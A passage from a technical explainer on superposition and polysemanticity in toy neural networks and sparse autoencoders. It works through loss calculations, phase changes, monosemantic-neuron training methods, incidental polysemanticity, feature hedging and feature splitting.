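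Suppose first that the features are independent and equally important. The network can keep one of them, with W = [1, 0]. It then reconstructs the first feature exactly, and the best it can do for the second is to output the average value, p/2, every time. The loss is the variance of the second feature:

cost of keeping one = p/3 − p²/4

Or it can store both in opposite directions, like the on-or-off pair described earlier, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When both features are active, the stronger one comes out too small by the value of the weaker one, and the weaker one comes out as zero. Both errors equal the weaker value. The square of the smaller of two uniform random values averages 1/6, and both features are active on a share p² of inputs, so

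cost of sharing = 2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3

Sharing is cheaper if p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

If the second feature has an importance of only 0.1, the loss from keeping just the important feature is a tenth of what it was. The loss from sharing is (1 + 0.1) × p²/6, because errors on the important feature still count in full. The threshold therefore falls to 0.16.

| Density p | Equal importance: keep one | Equal importance: share | Second feature 0.1: keep the first | Second feature 0.1: share |
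|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.008 | 0.183 |

When features are rare and equally important, dropping one increases the loss about 1/p times as much as making it share a dimension with another feature, where p is the probability that a feature is active. At p = 0.01, dropping it increases the loss about 100 times as much.

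Elhage and colleagues' phase diagram for this case shows how the network represents the second feature as its relative importance varies from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each point and discarded the one with the highest loss. In one region the network does not represent the second feature, in another it gives that feature the whole dimension, and in the third the two features share the dimension. The calculation above gives the same three outcomes. By symmetry, its threshold is also 0.16 when the second feature is ten times as important as the first, so the density below which the features share the dimension is highest when they are equally important.

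Elhage and colleagues call the switch a phase change. Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with density, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where the two loss curves cross.

The number 4/7 is less certain than the jump itself because it comes from comparing only two fixed arrangements. Adjusting the lengths and biases can only reduce the loss from sharing, so sharing is certainly better than keeping one feature when p is below 4/7, and may be better when p is somewhat above it. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly. In some places the best weights changed gradually, which explains a blurry patch in the diagram where the three regions meet. He also found a "confused feature" solution for dense, important features, in which both have nearly the same weight, 1/√2, and the network outputs their average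 for each. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature with a bias. Without a bias, keeping one feature gives a loss of p/3, so averaging is better.

The threshold also depends on the values features take. The earlier figure of 1/2, from Shi and colleagues, is for on-or-off features and assumes that the network reconstructs the dropped feature as zero. Reconstructing it as its average instead would lower the threshold to 1/3. One shouldn't apply any of these numbers to a real model, but in every version, sharing is better than dropping a feature once the features are rare enough.

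### How much of a dimension each feature gets

The number of dimensions per feature is an average over the whole network. To see what happens to a single feature, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. In an opposite pair, each feature adds 1 to the other's denominator, so both get 1/2.

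In the networks with 400 features, the values clustered at a few fractions as the density changed, rather than spreading evenly between 0 and 1. Each of these fractions corresponds to a regular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each | Dot products with the other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 with all three |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 with both |
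| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | +0.31 with two, −0.81 with two |

Another cluster appeared at 3/8, for eight features in three dimensions. In the first three shapes all interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it when only one feature is active. The pentagon packs features more tightly but has some positive interference and needs negative biases. Even the triangle fails if all three features are equally active, since their directions then add up to zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder could tell that input from one with no active features.

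The features in larger networks mostly formed several such shapes, each in its own set of dimensions at right angles to the rest, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an opposite pair, with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2 per feature, instead of 3/5 for all five.

When one feature's density differs from the others', the arrangement of features first distorts, then changes to a different shape. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each with a density of 0.05, and varied the density of one. Making that feature more common pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer brought them closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature not represented.

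Training didn't always find the best solution, though. With two hidden dimensions, the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. So a single run that ends in an odd arrangement is weak evidence about what a given density produces. They also suspected that the regular shapes were at least partly a quirk of this toy model.

### Features that occur together

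So far the features have been independent. To test correlated features, Elhage and colleagues made sets of features that were always active on the same inputs, though with independent values. For anticorrelated features, they allowed only one feature in a set to be active at a time.

When the model had enough dimensions, training put correlated features at right angles. In a model with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlap was between features from different sets. When the model had too few dimensions, correlated features ended up side by side. Anticorrelated features ended up in opposite directions.

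Extending the two-feature calculation shows why. The table gives the loss for each arrangement of two equally important features in one dimension, each with density 0.1. "Same direction" means both features have weight 1/√2, so the network stores only their sum.

| How the features occur | Keep one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
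| Always together | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Never together | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |

Representing two features in opposite directions adds no loss if they are never active together. If they are always active together, it gives slightly higher loss than not representing them at all, and merging them into one direction gives the lowest loss. The merged direction encodes roughly how strongly the pair is active, but not how the total divides between the two features.

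Whether pairs merge also depends on density. In an experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged below a density of about 0.05. One pair merged between about 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. At still higher densities, the solution resembled principal component analysis (PCA), a method that keeps the few directions along which data vary most. Merging is a problem for anyone looking for single-concept units, because the network itself no longer separates the two concepts. SAEs can merge correlated features for a different reason, namely having too few latents.

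Real correlations involve more than pairs of features. Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks on 12 features correlated in a circle, like the months, so that neighbours occurred together most often. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. So a ReLU network uses correlations when it has very few dimensions and filters out interference when it has more.

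Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours the circle. Filtering needs a direction of length about 1 for every represented feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features, while in a PCA-like solution they add up to only the number of dimensions. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, related words formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800. The clusters came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

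Correlations between features also make their arrangement more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports how similar the overlaps between features were across ten networks trained from different seeds, measured by the correlation between the networks' tables of cosine similarities. The similarity was about 0.17 to 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 when features were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations ran through the whole set. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that comparing networks might reveal polysemantic neurons, assuming each network would mix features at random. These results suggest that the method would work badly on correlated data, because different networks would mix the same features.

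### Which features get their own dimension

The phase diagram covers only two or three features at a time. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general rule by treating dimensions as a limited resource that many features share. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets, the same quantity as its dimensionality. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and their sum can't exceed the number of hidden dimensions.

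Suppose that a little more capacity for any feature lowers the loss. At the best allocation, extra capacity must lower the loss at the same rate for all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. These features are of middling importance and share dimensions. The most important features, for which the rate would still be higher than this at capacity 1, each have their own dimension. The least important, for which it would be lower even at capacity 0, are not represented.

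There is a middle group of features that share dimensions only if each increase in capacity helps less than the last. If each increase helps more, the best allocation gives every feature either a whole dimension or none. Scherlis and colleagues analysed when each case holds in a network with a squaring activation function, whose task was to predict a weighted sum of squared features. They found that it depends on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square, which is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. Features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis k is above 3. In that case, the features with importance between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share, where λ is a cutoff set by the number of dimensions.

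If a feature has density p, meaning it is nonzero on a share p of inputs, and its nonzero values are uniform between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is 1.8/p. Sharing is then possible only below a density of 0.6. At a density of 0.05, the kurtosis is 36, and the most important feature that shares can be up to 17.5 times as important as the least important one. At 0.5, the kurtosis is 3.6, and the factor is only 1.3. Sparser data should therefore make even fairly important features share.

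Importance can still outweigh sparsity. In their example with six features and three neurons, five of the features are equally important. If the sixth is at least 2.5 times as important as the others, it gets its own dimension no matter how high the kurtosis is.

The rule about equal gains is quite general, but the threshold of 3 is specific to this network. The geometry is too, since the squaring network's shared features formed one large block with little internal order, unlike the small regular shapes found with the ReLU. Kshitij Sachan also reproduced the original phase diagrams and reported that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

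### How much superposition can gain

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how large the advantage of superposition can get in a close relative of the toy model. The network has no bias, all features are equally important, feature values are symmetric around zero, and the output activation raises its input to an odd power q, such as 3. This activation shrinks all small interference, rather than removing negative interference as a ReLU does. With q = 3, for example, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001.

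The gain is the reduction in loss compared with always outputting zero. Without superposition, the best possible gain is proportional to pm, where m is again the number of hidden dimensions. A linear network does no better. With superposition and very sparse features, the best gain is proportional to pm^q, if there are more than m^q features to represent. For a cubic activation (q = 3) and 10 dimensions, this gain is about 100 times larger, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

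The two bounds match when features are very sparse, meaning that p is at most about 1/m^q, or one in a thousand in this example. At higher densities, the lower bound grows only as mp^(1/q), while the upper bound, for well-behaved feature values, levels off at a value proportional to m. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner ran numerical optimisations with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions, and the results fitted the theory at low densities but didn't show which bound is closer at higher ones.

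The proof also relies on a carefully constructed set of directions, and they doubt that gradient descent would find such a structured set. The result therefore shows that sparse features make large gains from superposition possible, but not that trained networks achieve them.

### What should carry over to real networks

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the regular shapes and how those shapes form during training.

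Their evidence from real networks was circumstantial. In Inception v1, a larger share of neurons is polysemantic in later layers, where features such as a dog's floppy ear are presumably rarer than the simple edges that early layers detect. Neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model also tend to be very polysemantic, and that layer may need many rare features, for example to tell the English "die" from the German one. Both observations fit the toy model, but layers differ in many other ways, and nobody had varied feature density in those networks while holding the rest fixed.

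The case for superposition in language models rests more on how rare some of their features must be. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know of people, including some of the paper's authors, who probably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens (words and word fragments). In the two-feature calculation, dropping a feature at that density adds about a million times as much loss as letting it share a dimension. The calculation assumes that the two features are equally important and independent, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in text. Predicting how many features a given model will put in superposition would require knowing their density and importance, and Elhage and colleagues left open how to estimate either.

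## Getting single-feature neurons in a toy model: width, bias and L1

Elhage and colleagues' first toy model had no activation function on its hidden layer, so nothing tied a feature to any particular neuron. When that layer has a ReLU, features tend to line up with neurons, although several may line up with the same one.

### An activation function on the hidden layer

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, used an ablation study on autoencoders to test the role of the activation function. One version applies tanh, an S-shaped function, to each neuron separately, so hᵢ becomes tanh(hᵢ). The other applies tanh to the length of the whole activation vector and keeps its direction, so h becomes tanh(‖h‖) × h/‖h‖. The two functions give the same output for vectors that lie along a neuron axis and differ only for other vectors. Bird also removed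 other parts of the network that could favour particular directions. The activations tended to collect in discrete clusters arranged around the axes with the first function, but stayed continuous with the second.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They used 10 features and 5 neurons, with each feature 25% less important than the one before. For each density they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

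| Feature density | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features on the shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Features that share neurons each have their own pattern of activation across them. With three features on two neurons, for example, one feature activates both neurons, and the remaining two each activate one neuron and suppress the other. At the lowest densities, every feature activates a pair of neurons, and the five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature.

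The hidden ReLU in this model does nothing useful for the task. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, so the neurons behave linearly. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinear step: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and 40 neurons, the neurons again went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became sparser. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would probably call it monosemantic.

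### A layer with neurons to spare

All of these sparse networks had fewer neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues wanted to change the number of neurons without changing the rest of the problem. Their network receives a compressed version of the features, x = Pf, where f holds 512 feature values and P is a fixed random matrix that turns them into 64 numbers. From these it has to recover the original features:

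y = L₂ ReLU(L₁x + b)

Training adjusts L₁, L₂ and b, but not P, so it cannot remove the overlap between features in the input. The standard version has 1,024 hidden neurons, two for every feature. Its feature density is 1/64, so inputs have eight active features on average.

Jermyn and colleagues first trained several networks that differed only in learning rate, the size of each training step. All of them reached essentially the same loss, but higher learning rates produced many more monosemantic neurons (those with a response ratio above 0.999). In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, 5 had two, and the other 4 had neurons that only just missed the threshold. At low learning rates, most of the polysemantic neurons fired for most of the features.

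The loss therefore does not indicate whether a network of this kind has single-feature neurons. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the networks had settled in different minima of the loss, because the number of single-feature neurons stopped changing once the loss had levelled off. They held this view only weakly and did not test it directly.

### Starting from a negative bias

In the trained networks, monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and polysemantic neurons had moderately positive ones. This makes sense because a compressed input contains a lot of interference, and a negative bias filters out small amounts of it.

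Jermyn and colleagues turned this observation into a training method. They lowered all the initial biases by 1. The typical input to a neuron at the start of training is about √(1/64), or 0.125, so no neuron fires and there is no gradient. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network still minimises the original loss.

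With this method, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. The exact starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√p, where p is the feature density. These networks ended up with 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature, and the number dropped quickly for starting biases closer to zero.

An L1 penalty on the hidden activations gave similar results. The best network with L1 was about as monosemantic as one trained with a negative initial bias, at a similar or slightly higher loss on the task. L1 changes the loss itself, and so favours solutions with less activity even if they do the task slightly worse. Too strong a penalty hurts performance, and too weak a penalty leaves more neurons polysemantic. The bias method only changes which of the existing solutions training finds. Its delicate setting is the rate of decay,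 because fast decay leaves more polysemantic neurons and slow decay makes training long. (This comparison may be less clean than it looks. The text gives the L1 networks an initial bias of zero, but the paper's list of training settings gives −1.)

Elhage and colleagues had also found that L1 on the hidden activations removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. With too few neurons for all the features, a network without superposition has to drop some of them. A network with spare neurons does not have to drop any, which is probably why monosemanticity raised the loss so little in Jermyn and colleagues' models.

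### The number of neurons

Jermyn and colleagues then varied the number of neurons from 16 upwards. The loss fell until there were about as many neurons as features and changed little after that, while the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. The share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature. The largest networks were still gaining monosemantic neurons when training ended, so longer training might have moved this peak.

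The negative initial bias produced more monosemantic neurons than the usual starting point near zero, but its effect on the loss depended on width:

| Neurons, for 512 features | Loss with the negative initial bias |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | slightly lower |

Even with fewer neurons than features, a large fraction of the neurons became monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues say this did not hurt performance, but their own curves show that it reduced performance slightly from 256 to 512 neurons. They tentatively suggest that polysemanticity is how a network copes with having too few neurons for its task.

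Wide layers require a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried to reduce it by removing a random set of connections before training and never restoring them. Removing even a modest share of the connections raised the loss considerably. Fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

### Other activation functions and uneven frequencies

The bias method also works with the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs. Any sufficiently negative starting bias works with a ReLU, but with a GeLU the number of monosemantic neurons peaks sharply at a starting bias of about −1, close to the bottom of the dip. With a GeLU, the initial weights must also be small enough for the bias to matter. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.

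In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons and no special starting bias on inputs from 25 clusters. Some input coordinates indicate the cluster, and the correct output depends on a different coordinate in each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels. A neuron counts as specialised if its weights point almost entirely along the two coordinates that matter for one cluster. The last two columns below count specialised neurons that get more than half of their total squared activation from that cluster. These counts are approximate because they are calculated by multiplying the paper's averages.

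| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised (% of active) | Mostly one cluster (% of active) | Mostly one cluster (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 10 | 401 |
| GeLU | 431 | 78 | 36 | 153 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44 | 42 | 172 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58 | 41 | 103 |

ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated functions, which multiply two separate transformations of the input. They have the highest share of single-cluster neurons. ReLU has the lowest share but the largest number, because it uses many more neurons. The criterion for a single-cluster neuron is much looser than a response ratio of 0.999, and each input belongs to only one cluster, which makes clusters easier to separate than features that occur together. Still, single-cluster neurons can clearly develop in ordinary wide networks.

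Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. To imitate this, Jermyn and colleagues made the density of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−1.1), similar to the distribution of word frequencies in text. High learning rates and negative biases again produced more monosemantic neurons. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, probably because the network was still learning the rarest features, which contribute very little to the loss. Stopping training when the loss looks flat may therefore prevent neurons for rare features from forming.

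### The polysemantic neurons that remain

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of neurons that fired for most features. With 64 input dimensions, 65 neurons had positive biases, regardless of the learning rate. With 32 dimensions there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 there were 130.

To find out what these neurons do, Jermyn and colleagues split a trained network into its negative-bias and positive-bias neurons. They then switched on one feature at a time, raised its strength from 0 to 1, and recorded what each part added to the output.

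The negative-bias part consists mainly of monosemantic neurons. For a feature with one such neuron, this part contributes nothing until the feature's strength reaches about 0.4, and then its contribution rises in a straight line to slightly below the true value. Below 0.4, an apparent signal is more likely to be interference than a real feature. In a network trained at a density of 1/256, where interference is less common, the threshold is about 0.3. A second monosemantic neuron for the same feature adds another bend to the line, so the output can climb steeply at first and then follow the true value closely.

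The positive-bias part adds a small, nearly constant slope of 0.09 to 0.16 to the output for most features. Even a weak signal has some chance of being real, so the best estimate is a little above zero. Together, the polysemantic neurons compute something close to a linear function, and their positive biases keep the ReLU from cutting them off. A linear function of 64 inputs has a rank of at most 64, so using many more than 64 neurons for it adds little. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why there was always at least one more than 64. A rank-64 projection spread evenly over 512 features returns 64/512 = 0.125 of each, which is about the slope observed.

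These neurons do something simple as a group, though each would look uninterpretable on its own. They make up only about 6% of the layer. Nobody yet knows what the neurons in the most polysemantic networks compute.

### Where the method works less well

Jermyn and colleagues tested two other tasks. In the first, the network had to turn one random 64-number compression of the features, Pf, into another, Qf. Networks with a negative initial bias again learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

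This task is closer to an SAE's than the original task was, because the network never sees the individual features, even as targets. But no linear function can compute Qf exactly from Pf, so separating the features helps the network do the task, whereas an SAE needs a sparsity term to encourage that separation.

In the second, harder task, the network received a compressed version of the difference between two feature vectors and had to output the absolute value of the difference for each feature. With 2,048 neurons, the more monosemantic networks now had a lower loss. But a starting bias of −1 was no longer enough, and several networks stayed largely polysemantic. A higher learning rate and slower bias decay both helped. Jermyn and colleagues think the network needs longer to learn this task, and that with fast decay the biases leave the useful negative range too early. The right decay rate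 therefore depends on how quickly the network learns, which isn't known in advance. They suggested a penalty that keeps pulling biases towards a negative value, and preliminary experiments with it were promising.

### Sharing a neuron by chance

Even with enough neurons to give each feature its own, a network may put two features on the same neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, describes how random starting weights can cause this. Its network resembles the first toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with a linear hidden layer and a ReLU on the output. It has at least as many neurons as features, no biases, and an L1 penalty on its hidden activations. Each training input has exactly one active feature.

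Let w be a feature's direction, with one weight wₖ for each neuron. Leaving out interference and constant factors, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

(1 − ‖w‖²) × |wₖ| − λ

The first term pushes the weight vector's length towards 1 and is larger for larger weights. The second, from the L1 penalty, subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖w‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the vector's length approaches 1, until only one weight remains, usually the one that was largest at the start.

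Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its place on the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. This happens in half of the cases. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so

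expected number of shared neurons ≈ n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found the formula fairly accurate. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons. Their 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as L1.

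Once two features share a neuron, the L1 penalty makes it hard to separate them. To move a feature gradually to a free neuron, training has to pass through directions that use both neurons, such as (0.71, 0.71). These weights sum to 1.41, compared with 1 for a direction on a single neuron, so the penalty rises along the way. The move also doesn't improve the reconstruction, because the two features are never active together.

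A commenter on the report predicted that shared neurons would become much rarer if that last assumption were relaxed and features sometimes occurred together. One of the researchers agreed that the result depends on the assumption but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur. The report did not test how often features would have to co-occur to make shared neurons much rarer.

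L1 causes polysemanticity here but reduced it for Jermyn and colleagues. The penalty directly reduces the number of neurons per feature, while monosemanticity depends on the number of features per neuron. In a wide layer, using one neuron per feature usually produces monosemanticity because two features seldom end up on the same neuron. But the L1 penalty does not ensure that each feature gets a free neuron. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues also made sharing difficult. Their hidden ReLU cannot store a second feature as a negative activation, and their features sometimes occur together, so sharing a neuron would increase the loss.

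If features share a neuron because there are too few neurons, a layer with one neuron per feature may be enough to separate them, but sharing that arises by chance becomes rare only in far wider layers. To fix chance sharing, Lecomte and colleagues propose duplicating the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. They had not tried this, and they left open whether one can tell the two causes apart in a trained network without knowing its training history.

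### Why sparser features can help or hurt

Elhage and colleagues found that sparser features made neurons more polysemantic, and Scherlis and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Jermyn and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their models had the most monosemantic neurons at a feature density of about 1/32 and almost none at 1/4. The results differ because the studies used different numbers of neurons.

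When a model has fewer neurons than features, rare features are more likely to share neurons, because sharing adds much less loss than dropping features when they are rare. Scherlis and colleagues also studied this case. In their model, giving a feature more capacity always lowers the loss, so with as many dimensions as features, each feature would get a whole dimension, however sparse it was.

Even with enough neurons, a network still has to recognise each feature in the compressed input, which is easier when few other features are active. As a rough estimate for the network of Jermyn and colleagues, two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√64 = 0.125. If k other features are active with strengths between 0 and 1, their combined false signal is typically about 0.125 × √(k/3).

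| Feature density | Average number of active features | Typical false signal | Result in the trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 2 | 0.10 | many monosemantic neurons if the bias decays slowly |
| 1/64 | 8 | 0.20 | many monosemantic neurons |
| 1/32 | 16 | 0.29 | highest number |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.58 | near the change to mostly polysemantic |
| 1/4 | 128 | 0.82 | almost no monosemantic neurons |

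An active feature has an average strength of 0.5. With eight active features, a neuron with a threshold of 0.4 filters out most of the interference. With 128, the interference is usually larger than the signal, so no threshold can separate the two. The change was gradual, unlike the abrupt switches in the narrow toy models. Jermyn and colleagues relate it to a result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse data from few measurements. Exact recovery of N features of density p needs at least on the order of Np log(1/p) dimensions, so it becomes impossible once too many features are active.

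The drop in monosemantic neurons at the sparse end, below 1/32, seems to be a side effect of the training method. Each feature appears less often in training, so the network learns it more slowly, and the negative bias has mostly decayed by the time it is needed. Slower decay brought back many of these neurons, and Jermyn and colleagues expected even slower decay and longer training to bring back more.

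A language model probably has many rare features and too few neurons for all of them, so their rarity favours features sharing neurons. An SAE trained on the same model's activations can have many more latents than the model has neurons. In that case, rarity should make the features easier to separate.

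## Choosing the dictionary size

As Shi and colleagues point out, an SAE's width (its number of latents) is a setting, distinct from the number of features the language model represents. Nobody knows that number, so a designer can't match the width to it. When a designer widens an SAE, some of the added latents represent features that had no latent before, some represent narrower versions of existing latents, and some stay idle. Having too few latents makes an SAE mix features and having too many makes it split them, but a real SAE can do both at once.

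### Too few latents: feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when there are too few latents to represent every feature, each latent still represents one feature cleanly if the missing features are independent of the others. If they are correlated, the latents usually take in parts of the missing features, which is called feature hedging.

Their simplest experiment has two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. Each feature is either absent or present with value 1. The SAE has a single latent, which mainly represents B because B is more common.

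A simplified least-squares calculation, which is not from the paper, shows what happens to A. Suppose the latent fires with activation 1 exactly when B is present, and ignore the sparsity penalty. The SAE can then produce only two reconstructions, the constant c when the latent is silent and c + d when it fires, where d is its decoder column. The squared error is lowest if each reconstruction equals the average activation vector for its group of inputs, so d is the difference between the two averages. Along B's direction this difference is 1. Along A's direction it is

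amount of A in the latent for B = P(A given B fires) − P(A given B silent)

If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the latent picks up +0.2 of A. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, it picks up −0.2. If A and B are independent, the probabilities are equal and it picks up none of A.

In the first case, the reconstruction contains half of A whenever B fires. This is never correct, since A is either fully present or absent, but it gives a lower average squared error than leaving A at 0.3. If B is present on a quarter of inputs, mixing lowers the average squared error by 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.0075, or about 3% of the error due to A. The gain is small, but mixing carries no offsetting penalty in the reconstruction error. If A had its own latent, mixing would only add error.

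The SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained behaved much as this calculation predicts.

| How A relates to B | P(A given B) | P(A given no B) | Predicted amount of A | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | B only |
| Occurs only with B | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | A at about a quarter of B's weight |
| More likely with B | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | some A with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
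| Less likely with B | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of A |

In the independent case, A ended up in the decoder bias instead, with a size of 0.2, its average value.

A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging only in the case where A sometimes occurs alone and the latent includes a positive amount of A. The latent then also fires when A occurs alone, which increases the penalty. If A never occurs without B, or if the latent contains a negative amount of A, mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. Adding a second latent solved the problem in the two cases where A and B are merely correlated. Where A occurs only with B, a second latent leads instead to absorption, which gets worse as the dictionary grows.

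Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2b. If a latent contains part of a missing feature, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the original latent. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. They gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training, then compared the original latents' decoder columns in the two versions. The hedging degree is the average size of the difference between these columns, projected onto the space spanned by the new latents' directions, minus the same quantity for random directions.

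The tested widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. L0 and the choice of layer mattered much less. But part of the decline with width may come from the measure itself, which involves adding 64 latents. That makes an SAE of 128 latents 50% larger and an SAE of 65,536 about 0.1% larger. In the larger SAE, most of the original latents are probably unrelated to the new ones, so the average would be low even if hedging were common.

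In one case study, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent learned to respond to stylesheets (CSS files) in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. This is only one example, but the two concepts are related in the way that should cause hedging.

Hedging may be hard to notice in a latent's strongest examples, where the main feature dominates. A latent that fires on every instance of a single token is a more visible sign of a narrow SAE. Bricken and colleagues found many of these in their narrowest SAEs, such as one for the letter P at the start of a word. These latents were odd because the model could handle such features without its MLP neurons. Wider SAEs had many latents for P in different contexts, which the narrow SAE had apparently merged.

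### Too many latents: feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a wider SAE replace one general latent. Bricken and colleagues compared the latents for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in three SAEs. They found one in the SAE with 512 latents, three in the SAE with 4,096, and many more in the SAE with 16,384. Of the three, one fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. The third seemed redundant until the researchers decoded its strongest examples and found that they encoded ordinary text.

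These distinctions also matter for the language model's predictions. After a single digit, for example, the next token is unlikely to start with another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of general mathematical words such as "denominator", while a narrower version for machine learning raised that of "dataset" and "classifier". Some narrower latents combined parts of several broader ones, so the latents did not form a neat tree.

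Each split latent can be monosemantic, but the general concept no longer has a latent of its own. Someone who wants to detect or remove everything about base64 has to find all the split latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that splitting also weakens measurements of individual latents, because each one carries only part of the concept's effect.

The L1 penalty encourages splitting even if the model doesn't represent the narrower concepts separately. Suppose an input contains "blue" and "square", each with value 1 and in perpendicular directions. Two latents reconstruct it with a penalty of 2λ. One latent for "blue square", pointing halfway between them, gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can represent every combination, but nine let the SAE use one latent per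 input instead of two. TopK similarly favours combined latents, because using one leaves room for another active latent.

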